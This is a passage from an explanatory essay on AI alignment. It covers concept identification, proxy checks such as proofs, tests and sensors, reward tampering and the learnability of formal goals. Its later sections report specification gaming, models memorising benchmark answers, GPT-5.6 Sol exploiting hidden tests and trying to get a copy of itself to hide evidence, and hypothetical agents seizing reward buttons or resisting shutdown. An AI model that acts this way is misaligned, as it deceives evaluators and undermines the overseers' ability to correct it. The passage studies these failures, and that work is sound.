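| Object | Strawberry? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A convincing imitation from a laboratory | No | Someone made it to look right |
| An atom-for-atom copy | No | Its properties go together because of the copying machine |
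| A berry grown from a synthesized copy of a strawberry's genome | No | Its genes go together because of the sequencing and synthesis |
| A strawberry that a robot picks in a field | Yes, if the method can also recognize gliders from guns | The usual cause is intact |

ARC considers the second answer correct and compares the case to that of a person who asks an AI for transport and doesn't want to be killed and replaced by a perfect copy. But this answer makes the method awkward for some goals. The copied strawberries in Yudkowsky's task wouldn't count as strawberries. A diamond maximizer would have to manufacture nearly all its diamonds, and if the training data contained only mined ones, the detector might reject its whole output. A new cancer drug would produce clear scans for a reason that never occurred in the training data. Unless ARC can separate the patient's health from how it came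 about, the method would warn against the discoveries the hospital bought the planner to make.

### Do learned models share human concepts?

These examples may make the problem look harder than it is. AIXI considers every possible program, but developers train neural networks on the same world people live in, so the concepts that are useful to people may also be useful in the networks. Wentworth and Lorell mention several signs of this. Children learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a concept for it. Researchers have found structures inside neural networks that seem to correspond to human concepts, and they can sometimes merge parts of separately trained networks. If a network already contains a concept close to "diamond", the designer only has to find it.

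*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a capable agent's behaviour reveals at least a model of its environment. To estimate how often action a leads from state s to state s′, a questioner offers the agent a choice of two goals. The first is to start with one action and then achieve the transition at most k times in n attempts. The second is to start with a different action and then achieve it more than k times. An agent that rarely fails will start with the action that belongs to the more likely goal, so the value of k at which it switches gives an estimate of the transition's probability. But the questioner has to state these goals in terms of the environment's states, and so can learn what the agent predicts about diamonds only if they can already say which states contain them.

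#### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known evidence that models share concepts concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality.

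Researchers test it by comparing how networks arrange the same items. A network turns each item into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. One measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours, uses a set of captioned pictures. It finds the ten pictures closest to each picture in a vision model, and the ten captions closest to each caption in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. With 1,024 captioned pictures, unrelated models would score about 1% (10/1,023). Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole arrangement, including distances.

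*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that much of the earlier evidence was misleading. Raw CKA scores rise when models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, which inflates the scores of larger models because they have more layers to try. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data could reach by chance.

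They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The representations of more capable models are more alike in which items are close together, but not in how far apart the items are.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this conclusion. They compared the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model. Capable models increasingly share these links too, so the agreement isn't limited to close neighbours. The agreement weakened when they also required the lengths of shared links or the distances to shared neighbours to match. In their strict settings, agreement stopped increasing with model size. They therefore agree with Gröger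 and colleagues that distances converge much less than relationships do.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes such disputes to differences in how strict the measures are. It also reports that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet. The evidence may therefore not apply to planning agents, since nearly all of it comes from models of images, video and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls the question largely unexplored for models that predict the results of actions. An agent that learned mainly from its own experience, as David Silver proposes, would have less human data to push it towards human categories.

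Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 for language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 0.864 for the same kinds of model with random, untrained parameters. The networks' shared design makes them similar at the start, and training makes them less similar. Given what Gröger and colleagues found about CKA, these figures shouldn't be taken as amounts of real agreement, but they show that a high raw score isn't evidence of shared learned concepts.

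#### Agreement between models and agreement with people

All these studies compare models with one another. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two models could also share a distinction that people can't adequately describe. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure doesn't settle what a representation is about. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. If something inside a model becomes active for every strawberry and every perfect imitation, it might represent strawberries, with some mistakes, or it might represent "strawberry or perfect imitation", with none. The difference matters to a designer who wants a real strawberry, because an imitation would satisfy a goal defined by the second representation.

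Nobody knows how different a very capable agent's concepts would be from ours. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers the extreme case where human concepts have no faithful translation into the agent's model, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit. Giving the agent human values would then be impossible. Present models are far from this extreme. For everyday concepts such as "strawberry", a designer can expect to find a representation in a trained network that matches the concept in nearly all ordinary cases. This makes the unknown representation a smaller obstacle than it is in AIXI.

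### Ordinary cases and strong optimization

A concept that is right in ordinary cases can still be wrong about a plan that nobody has tried. Suppose a model's concept of diamond also covers another crystal, which nobody has made and which takes half as much energy to produce. The model classifies every known stone correctly, so it agrees perfectly with human experts when tested on those stones. But an agent that uses this concept to maximize the amount of diamond, with a fixed supply of energy, scores twice as high by making the other crystal, so it makes no diamonds.

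A small average error gives little protection against an optimizer. If two concepts agree completely except in one case in a million, where there is one bit of uncertainty, the average uncertainty is a millionth of a bit. By Wentworth and Lorell's bound, this would be an excellent translation. But the average weights each case by how often it arises without intervention, and a planner can make the rare case happen every time. The evidence from neural networks has the same weakness. It shows that models put similar items near each other, but a maximizer looks for the edge of a category. The edge depends on the distances between items, which is where models agree least.

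An error in the model's concept of diamond does harm only if the planner can exploit it and would gain by doing so, for example through a cheaper product or a higher score. An agent that has to get one diamond for a ring will probably buy it from a jeweller, because inventing a new crystal would be far more trouble. The concepts in current models may be good enough for a task of this size. But an agent that makes as much diamond as possible would need concepts that are right about materials that don't exist yet, and tests on existing materials can't establish that.

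## Checks that stand in for the outcome: proofs, tests and sensors

Designers usually reward an agent when some check succeeds, for example when a program passes its tests or a scan shows no tumour. They seldom define the goal directly in terms of a concept in the agent's world model, such as "diamond" or "cured". The goal predicate "the scan is clear" describes an image, so it differs from "the patient is cured", even though the two have the same truth value for most patients.

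A check can miss a real success, as when a scar looks like a tumour, or report a success that never happened. False successes are more dangerous under optimization, because a planner searches for whatever passes the check most reliably. Suppose a clear scan is normally wrong for only 1 patient in 1,000. A planner might still find a drug that hides tumours from the scanner and does nothing else. If the drug produces a clear scan 99% of the time and the best real treatment does so only 60% of the time, the planner will choose the drug, and nearly all the resulting clear scans will be wrong.

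In specification gaming, or reward hacking, an agent satisfies the letter of a formal objective in a way its designer did not want. For example, designers wanted an agent to win a boat race in the video game CoastRunners, but it collected points by driving in circles while its boat was on fire. An agent has more room for such behaviour when the check follows the outcome less closely.

| Goal | Check | How the check can pass without the outcome |
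|---|---|---|
| Win at Go | Count the final board | It can't, because the count defines winning |
| Prove a theorem | A program verifies every step | The formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant |
| Fix a bug | Run a set of tests | The code fails on inputs that no test covers, or the agent gets at the tests |
| Cure a patient | Scans and blood tests | Something other than health causes the reading |

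### Proofs that a program can check

Formal mathematics comes closest to Go. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A statement in Lean acts as a specification, and a proof is a piece of data that meets it. For example, the statement that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" specifies a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Writing this function proves the statement. A part of Lean called the kernel checks whether the data meets the specification. People mostly build proofs with tactics, which are short commands that each change the list of goals still to prove.

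*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind agent that treats proving as a single-player game. The state is the list of known facts and remaining goals, and an action is a tactic. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each tactic until it completes the proof or runs out of time. A proof that needs 12 more tactics gives a return of −12, so training favors short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the return is that of the longest part. Parts that need 5 and 3 tactics give a return of −5 instead of −8, which encourages the agent to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. As in AlphaGo, a neural network suggests moves and estimates their value, and a tree search tries them out.

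AlphaProof's designers had to close at least one loophole. In Lean, people write the keyword "sorry" in place of an unfinished part of a proof so that they can carry on with the rest. An agent could use it to clear any goal without proving it. AlphaProof's environment therefore rejects every tactic whose result contains the keyword, and Lean's kernel checks the whole proof at the end.

A prover needs many different problems to practise on, and people have written relatively few in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, and it turned about 1 million problems into around 80 million formal statements. Some of them don't match the original problem. This hardly matters for training, because AlphaProof chooses at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement, and it can practise on a mistranslated one just as well.

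At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Each took two to three days of further training on variants of the problem. Together with a geometry program, it scored 28 out of 42 points, earning a silver medal and falling one point short of gold. Other systems have since overtaken it. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two agents that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and two that formalized solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

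#### Whether the statement says what the mathematician meant

The kernel can check that a proof proves a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that if a − b = 0 then a = b, and declares a and b to be natural numbers. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 and the formal statement is false.

An error in the other direction does more harm. If a mistake in the conditions requires n to be both greater than 5 and less than 3, no such n exists, so every claim about such an n is true. An agent could then prove the flawed formal version of a famous conjecture in a few steps, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

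Proof checking has another gap when a problem asks for an answer. "Find all functions with this property" has a correct but useless answer, the set of all functions with this property. A person would reject it immediately, but the kernel would accept it. For the Olympiad, DeepMind used its language model Gemini to generate hundreds of candidate answers to such problems. AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones and then tried to prove the remaining candidates.

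Mistranslations are common even in collections that researchers use to measure progress. The best known is miniF2F, a set of school competition problems. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on a corrected version, and they advise caution in comparing its score with those of other systems, which may have used different versions. Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh checked the whole set in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) and reported that the formal and informal statements don't match for more than half of the problems. Their count includes simplifications as well as outright errors, so proofs of the mismatched statements can still have value. But a prover's score on the original set partly measures success at problems that differ from the intended ones.

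Because of this risk, experts translated the Olympiad problems by hand. That was practical because a statement is usually only a few lines long, even when its proof is much longer. People can read the statement before the search starts, and the prover can't change it afterwards, though a stronger prover is more likely to find an error in it. A hospital planner's actions, however, can change the relation between scans and health.

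Checking the statement gets harder when it depends on new definitions. Competition problems draw on a fixed library of concepts, as Hubert and colleagues acknowledge, while research mathematicians often invent their own. A theorem about a new kind of object is only as good as the object's definition, and few people may understand it well enough to spot a mistake.

### Tests that stand in for working software

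A proof covers every case, but a test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A program may sort 20 test lists correctly and fail on the next one. A program that only stores the 20 answers would also pass. If the agent can edit the test files, it can make every test pass.

Developers train and compare coding agents on tests of this kind. The best-studied are those of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark whose tasks come from 12 open-source software projects. The agent receives a report of a fault and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it, then changes the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already passed and should still pass, so they serve as a side-effect clause for the behaviour the programmers thought to test. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

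#### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI knew that some of these tests were unfair. In 2024 it had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this set later rose only six points in half a year, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. It published the result in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

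The audit covered 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests insist on details that the description doesn't mention. One task asks for a change to a diagram tool. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.
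- In 18.8%, the tests cover additional work. One description reports a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that repaired three.
- The remaining 5.1% have other problems.

The 59.4% is a share of only the problems OpenAI selected, which were ones its model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that fails those 82 and solves the rest scores 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score one could expect from good programming alone.

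Some models nevertheless passed tests that were almost impossible to pass fairly. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then probed one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce original repairs or task details from memory. An unfair test therefore lowers scores and also rewards agents for something other than programming, in this case for having seen the answer.

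#### Tests that accept incomplete code

An audit that starts from failures will find few tests that are too easy, since agents tend to pass those. OpenAI's next audit also looked at successes. It covered SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that OpenAI had recommended and on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

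An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers judged each task, identifying 249, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the real number could be higher.

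Most of the flaws resemble those in the earlier audit, but some tests check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. The engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between them.

If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and so could copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The copied code presumably works, which is enough for someone who only wants the fault repaired, but the benchmark was supposed to test whether the model could repair it unaided.

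#### How to score an agent that cheats

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, encountered a more active form of the problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR's suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

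METR (2026) defines cheating as improving one's result by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using forbidden strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it found hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to discover what the hidden tests were. The estimated time horizon then depends on how METR scores such attempts:

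| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The largest is more than 20 times the smallest, although all three come from the same attempts. Leaving the attempts out is not a neutral compromise, because it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

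The usual rule amounts to a new goal predicate, "passes the tests and doesn't cheat". METR also has to check the added condition, and can only count the cheating it detects. It found the model's misbehaviour fairly open, and takes this as a good sign that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. But it would worry more if a later model seemed to behave much better, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI approved the post before publication, but METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

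An agent can also go outside its test environment to learn about the check. METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

### Sensors that stand in for facts

In the physical world a check needs a sensor, and an agent may be able to act on the sensor as well as on the thing it measures. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined the extreme case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. A device called the delusion box sits between the agent and the world. When the world sends the observation o, the agent receives d(o), where d is any function the agent chooses. The agent can leave its observations unchanged by choosing d(o) = o, or replace them with any others.

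A reward-maximizing agent that receives its reward as part of its input will set the box to deliver the highest possible reward at every step, since no treatment could earn more. An agent whose goal is a condition on its observations will set the box to produce observations that meet the condition. An agent whose only goal is to predict its next observation can use the box to make its inputs constant, which makes them easy to predict. Of the agents that Ring and Orseau considered, only the one that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box. It values observations that rule out hypotheses about the world, and it can't learn anything from a signal it has set itself. But a hospital can't give such an agent any goal except gaining knowledge.

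Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward instead of improving what the reward is meant to measure. With the delusion box, tampering takes no effort and always works. A real agent would have to break into a scanner or deceive a technician, which takes effort and may fail, so it might do better by treating the patient. Tampering becomes more worthwhile as the agent becomes more capable or the task becomes harder.

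#### Goals on observations and goals on modelled states

The designer could instead define the goal on the agent's model of the world. A goal on observations scores each plan by the readings it will produce, whereas a goal on modelled states scores it by the state of the world the model predicts and uses the readings only as evidence about that state. Bill Hibbard proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) as an answer to the delusion box.

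Suppose a treatment cures 60% of patients, and 5% recover without it. The scan is clear for 95% of those who are cured and 10% of those who aren't, so the chance of a clear scan after treatment is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61. The planner could also replace the scanner's image with a healthy one.

| Plan | Chance of a clear scan | Chance of a cure |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | 61% | 60% |
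| Replace the image | 100% | 5% |

A planner with the goal "clear scan" replaces the image with a healthy one, while a planner with the goal "cured" treats the patient. The second planner knows that a replaced image would look healthy whatever the patient's condition, so it would learn nothing about the patient from it. It also has a reason to keep the scanner working, because accurate scans help it choose the next treatment.

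This repair removes the agent's incentive to deceive itself, but the designer still has to work out which states of the model correspond to "cured". This is the ontology identification problem again. Hibbard accepted that his method needs prior assumptions about the environment, because the designer must describe something the agent has yet to discover.

The agent also has to judge every plan with the beliefs and the goal it has now. If it used the beliefs it would hold afterwards, it could score highly by damaging its own model until it believed that everyone was well. However, an agent that judges plans by its present goal has a reason to prevent people from changing that goal.

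If the hospital uses training to teach the agent what "cured" means, rewarding it after clear scans, the agent's experience will fit "the scan is clear" at least as well as "the patient is cured". To teach the agent the difference, the hospital needs cases in which only one of the two is true, and a better way of finding out which patients are well.

A designer can fix an agent's goal without fixing its supervision. The agent may aim at the patient's health while the hospital can still judge its success only from scans and blood tests. Defining the goal over modelled states, such as the patient's health, gives the agent less reason to deceive the hospital, unless the hospital would otherwise stop a plan that the agent rates highly.

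### Rewards built from measured quantities

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn from sensors on a much larger scale. Developers now train many language models by having a person judge whether an answer is good before seeing what it leads to. Silver and Sutton object that the agent then can't discover a strategy that the person underrates. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of the agent's actions. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. A language tutor could use exam results, and an agent that works on global warming could use measurements of carbon dioxide. People's reports can also be grounded if they describe a result, such as whether a headache has gone or a cake tasted good.

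No single measurement expresses everything a user might want, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that adapts. A neural network takes in the measurements and the agent's conversations with the user, and returns one number. If the user asks for better fitness, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The system then optimizes at two levels:

- The agent chooses actions that maximize the total of rθ(x), where x stands for the measurements and θ for the settings of the reward network.
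- A process above it adjusts θ so that the user reports more satisfaction with the results.

A small amount of feedback could direct a large amount of learning this way. Silver and Sutton hope that it would also make mistakes correctable. If an agent made too many paperclips, people would become visibly concerned, and the system would change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise one another's goals when they see someone gaming the system, but add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

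#### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of agents like these. He works full-time on how to give such agents safe goals, and he thinks the proposal would fail. His examples take the suggested measurements literally:

- An agent with a reward for steps could strap the user's fitness tracker to a machine that shakes paint, or force the user to exercise under threat of death.
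- An agent with a reward for a Spanish exam in five years' time could spend the years acquiring money and copies of itself, in case they turn out to be useful, or threaten the examiner.
- An agent with a reward for the user's satisfaction could force the user to report satisfaction.

These failures need different remedies. The paint shaker falsifies a sensor reading, so a goal defined over modelled steps would rule it out. Forced exercise produces real steps and perhaps real fitness, so it would satisfy even a goal defined over modelled states. That goal omits the user's freedom, as did the proxies of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

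Byrnes doesn't think the upper level of the proposal helps. He imagines a reward network with 100 settings, one for each measurement. If every combination of settings makes a powerful agent dangerous, choosing cleverly between them doesn't help. He calls the range of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one could treat the user's feedback as the agent's only real reward, but then the agent has a direct reason to control the feedback.

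He also expects trial and error to stop working. Today, designers who see an agent driving its boat in circles switch it off and change the reward. A sufficiently good planner would foresee this and try to prevent it, perhaps by behaving well until nobody could switch it off. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, he stresses that designers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language, so the common sense a language model applies to requests doesn't carry over. Designers could have a language model do the scoring, but the agent would then try to exploit its judgements.

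Byrnes's argument is strongest for an agent with great abilities and few restrictions. He supports the claim that every setting is dangerous with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward function that someone writes down, which is persuasive but isn't a proof. A fitness app that can only send messages can't imprison its user, so a reward based on heart rate and complaints might work well enough, and Silver and Sutton's corrections would probably arrive in time. Both sides could accept this, but they disagree about whether the corrections would still arrive in time with much more capable agents. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver argues that feedback from distressed people could make such systems safer than today's, but he doesn't claim to have the answer and calls for much more research.

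One reply to Byrnes is that feedback would prevent the worst examples, because a young agent couldn't yet force anyone to approve of it and would learn that trying leads to bad results. Byrnes answers that a chess program learns early that losing its queen is bad, but can still discover later, once it is strong, that sacrificing the queen can win. An agent that keeps exploring may likewise return to coercion once it can succeed.

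#### Rewards that wait for the result

Another commenter suggested that specification gaming might hold back dangerous agents. An agent that earns rewards for research papers that only look good won't learn to do good research, so developers would have to solve the problem before their agents became very capable. The commenter pointed out that AlphaZero learned in games, where the rules left almost nothing to exploit.

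Byrnes thinks developers can easily get around this by giving a person a button that delivers the reward and telling them to press it only when they are sure they won't regret it. In his example, an agent must earn a billion dollars legally. The owner waits, checks the bank account, investigates how the money got there, and then presses the button. Nobody needs to understand the agent's methods, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Rewards would be rare, but Byrnes expects any agent with human-level abilities to cope with that.

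The commenter replied that waiting for human judgement would be slow and would give up most of the value of automation. Byrnes disagreed, since the agent does all the work and the person only inspects the result. But he says the button works only where people can eventually recognize success, so he doesn't trust it for AI safety research, where experts have disagreed for years and a bad argument can convince them. It also works only until the agent can seize it, which he thinks better locks would delay but not prevent.

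A hospital could apply the same idea by withholding the reward until an independent clinic examines the patient five years later. If the clinic used a different type of scanner from the hospital's, this would expose a drug that only hides tumours from the hospital's scanner. But the agent would have to wait five years to learn from each patient, and a planner able to influence the clinic would still have an incentive to do so.

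#### The button and the wire behind it

Suppose the button sends its signal through a wire in the wall. Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer would cut into the wall and connect the wire directly, because that would give it more reward than persuading someone to press the button. The discussion of Byrnes's essay turned to whether an agent that learns from experience would do the same.

Byrnes thinks an agent that could use a wire to bypass its reward button might not do so. On his account, the agent comes to want the noticeable things that have usually come just before a reward, such as someone pressing the button. When it first considers the wire, it judges the plan by its existing values, and by those values bypassing the button is worth nothing. He compares it to a person who refuses to try an addictive drug because they understand how it works. If the agent did connect the wire once, the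 reward would change its values, and it would want to do so again. Even without using the wire, it might still try to take control of the button, which would itself be dangerous.

A commenter found this too fragile to rely on. An agent that is too simple might be content with videos of the button being pressed, a slightly cleverer one would want the real button, and a still cleverer one might follow the wire to its own reward circuit. Byrnes replied that the videos would soon lose their appeal because no reward follows them. But experience wouldn't deter the agent from connecting the wire, since that does bring a reward. Whether the agent connects it depends on what it has learned to value before it first gets the chance, which the reward formula doesn't determine.

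## Whether an agent given a formal goal will learn to pursue it

Training can fail to produce an agent that pursues a cure even if the hospital's definition of a cure is right, its terms refer to the right things in the agent's model, and every check gives the true answer. The agent may need more experience than anyone can provide, or it may learn to pursue something else that coincided with a cure during training.

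### How much experience a goal requires

An agent that learns from samples may draw unrepresentative ones, so no algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy every time. Researchers ask for a weaker guarantee, called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer picks two small numbers, ε and δ. A policy is approximately correct if its chance of achieving the goal is within ε of the best possible, and the agent must learn such a policy with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs must grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. These conditions must hold in every environment, because the agent doesn't know in advance which one it is in.

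Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a goal written in LTL, the language for conditions on histories, has this guarantee if and only if it is decidable within a finite horizon. This means that for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any history settle whether it satisfies the goal. "Delivered within 200 steps" meets this condition. ◇delivered and □¬ward don't, because however large H is, the parcel might still arrive later, or the robot might still enter the ward.

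#### A door with two buttons

The proof uses a pair of environments that a learner can't tell apart. Suppose a hospital robot stands in front of a locked storeroom with two buttons. Each press of the right button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the wrong button jams it permanently with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The goal is to open the door eventually, and a robot that knew the right button could succeed with probability 1 by pressing it repeatedly.

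During training the robot can press either button and start again whenever the door opens or jams. One such event is enough to show which button is which. Until then the robot can only guess, and in at least one of the two possible arrangements it will guess wrongly at least half the time. The chance of seeing nothing in N presses is (1 − p)^N, so training fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. To keep this at or below δ, the robot needs

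N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

The table uses δ = 0.1. Its last two columns give the chance of success that the robot loses by choosing the wrong button.

| p | Presses needed in training | Loss if the goal is "eventually" | Loss if the goal is "within 100 presses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 161 | 100% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 100% | 9.5% |
| 0.000001 | 1.6 million | 100% | 0.01% |

No finite number of presses is enough for every p, and the robot doesn't know p. If the goal only has to be met "eventually", choosing the wrong button is always disastrous, because the robot keeps pressing until the door jams. If the goal has a deadline, an event too rare to show up in training makes little difference to the outcome. For ε = 0.01, about 16,000 presses are enough whatever p is. If p is at least 0.0001, the robot will probably have seen which button works, and if p is smaller, the choice makes less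 than one percentage point of difference.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL goal without a finite horizon. The argument holds even if the learner has a simulator that can start from any state. They ran existing algorithms for LTL goals on an environment like this one, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms needed far more samples as p fell.

A robot may still learn an "eventually" goal quickly in practice. If p is 0.5, a few presses are enough. But however long the robot trains, the samples alone can't guarantee that its policy is close to the best one. Discounted rewards avoid this problem because the discount acts as a soft deadline, but Alur and colleagues proved that discounting can change which policy is best.

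#### Telling the agent something about its environment

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, restore the guarantee by giving the agent one more number, the ε-recurrence time T. An agent that follows a fixed policy eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps within which, even under the slowest policy, the agent has visited every state in such a set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. The agent's behavior up to step T therefore nearly always shows what it will keep doing forever. In the storeroom, T grows as p shrinks.

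Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent builds a model from the transitions it has observed. If it has tried an action fewer than k times in some state, the model treats that action as certain to achieve the goal.
2. It calculates the best policy in this model. The optimistic assumption sends it towards actions it hasn't tried enough.
3. It follows the policy for T steps from the starting state and updates the model.
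4. It repeats this until the policy can reach only well-tried actions within T steps.

The resulting policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Perez and colleagues ran one of their tests on a gridworld with 12 states, 4 actions and T = 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula sets k at about 71 million and guarantees only a success probability within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes. It found an optimal policy in every run they observed, so they suspect that k is larger than it needs to be.

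Someone has to supply T, because an agent that could reliably work it out from experience could obtain the guarantee that Yang and colleagues proved impossible. A designer who knows the probability of the rarest possible transition can calculate an upper limit on T, but the limit is very loose. With 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, the limit is about 22 billion steps. In a hospital, a designer couldn't calculate even this limit, because nobody knows the probability of the rarest relevant event.

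Another option is to weaken the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) presents an algorithm whose policies become optimal in the limit, as training continues indefinitely. It covers goals of reaching some state and, by way of these, LTL goals in general. A hospital that has to stop training at some point would still not know how good its policy was.

#### Environments without dead ends

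*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) restricts both the goal and the environment. Omega-regular goals are conditions on endless histories that a machine with finite memory can recognize, and they include everything LTL can express. The method covers a subclass called absolute liveness, in which adding anything to the start of a successful history leaves it successful. This subclass includes ◇delivered and □◇checked, because a bad start never rules out success, but not □¬ward, because a single visit to the ward makes the whole history a failure.

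The environment has to be "communicating", meaning that from any state some policy can lead to any other, so nothing in it is irreversible. This removes the conflict Alur and colleagues found between frequent checks and the risk of a permanent breakdown.

The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever its reward machine records a step that counts towards the goal, such as a completed check. The machine's memory can get stuck in a state from which no further step counts, even if nothing has gone wrong in the world, so the agent can reset the memory at a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, a policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of achieving the goal. Differential Q-learning, a standard algorithm, finds such a policy during one continuous run, so nobody has to return the world to its starting state.

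Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two older ones that use discounted rewards and normally rely on restarts. They tested 200 random settings of each method in small environments of up to 2,592 states, training each setting for 10 million steps without restarts. In many environments, no setting of the older methods worked, but some settings of the new method achieved the goal with probability 1 in every environment. When the older methods were allowed restarts, neither approach was consistently faster. The new method took 1 second on a small frozen lake, compared with 10 and 20 seconds for the others, but was about five times slower on the "doublegrid" task.

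A hospital isn't a communicating environment, since no policy can bring back a patient who has died. The method suits work such as cleaning or monitoring equipment, where a robot can still succeed after it fails.

#### What a deadline costs

A deadline makes a goal learnable in any environment, but it also changes the goal. Suppose a robot has 200 steps to deliver a parcel. One route takes 210 steps and always gets the parcel there. A shortcut down a staircase takes 150, but the robot drops the parcel 70% of the time. The robot takes the staircase, because a parcel that arrives ten steps late counts as a failure.

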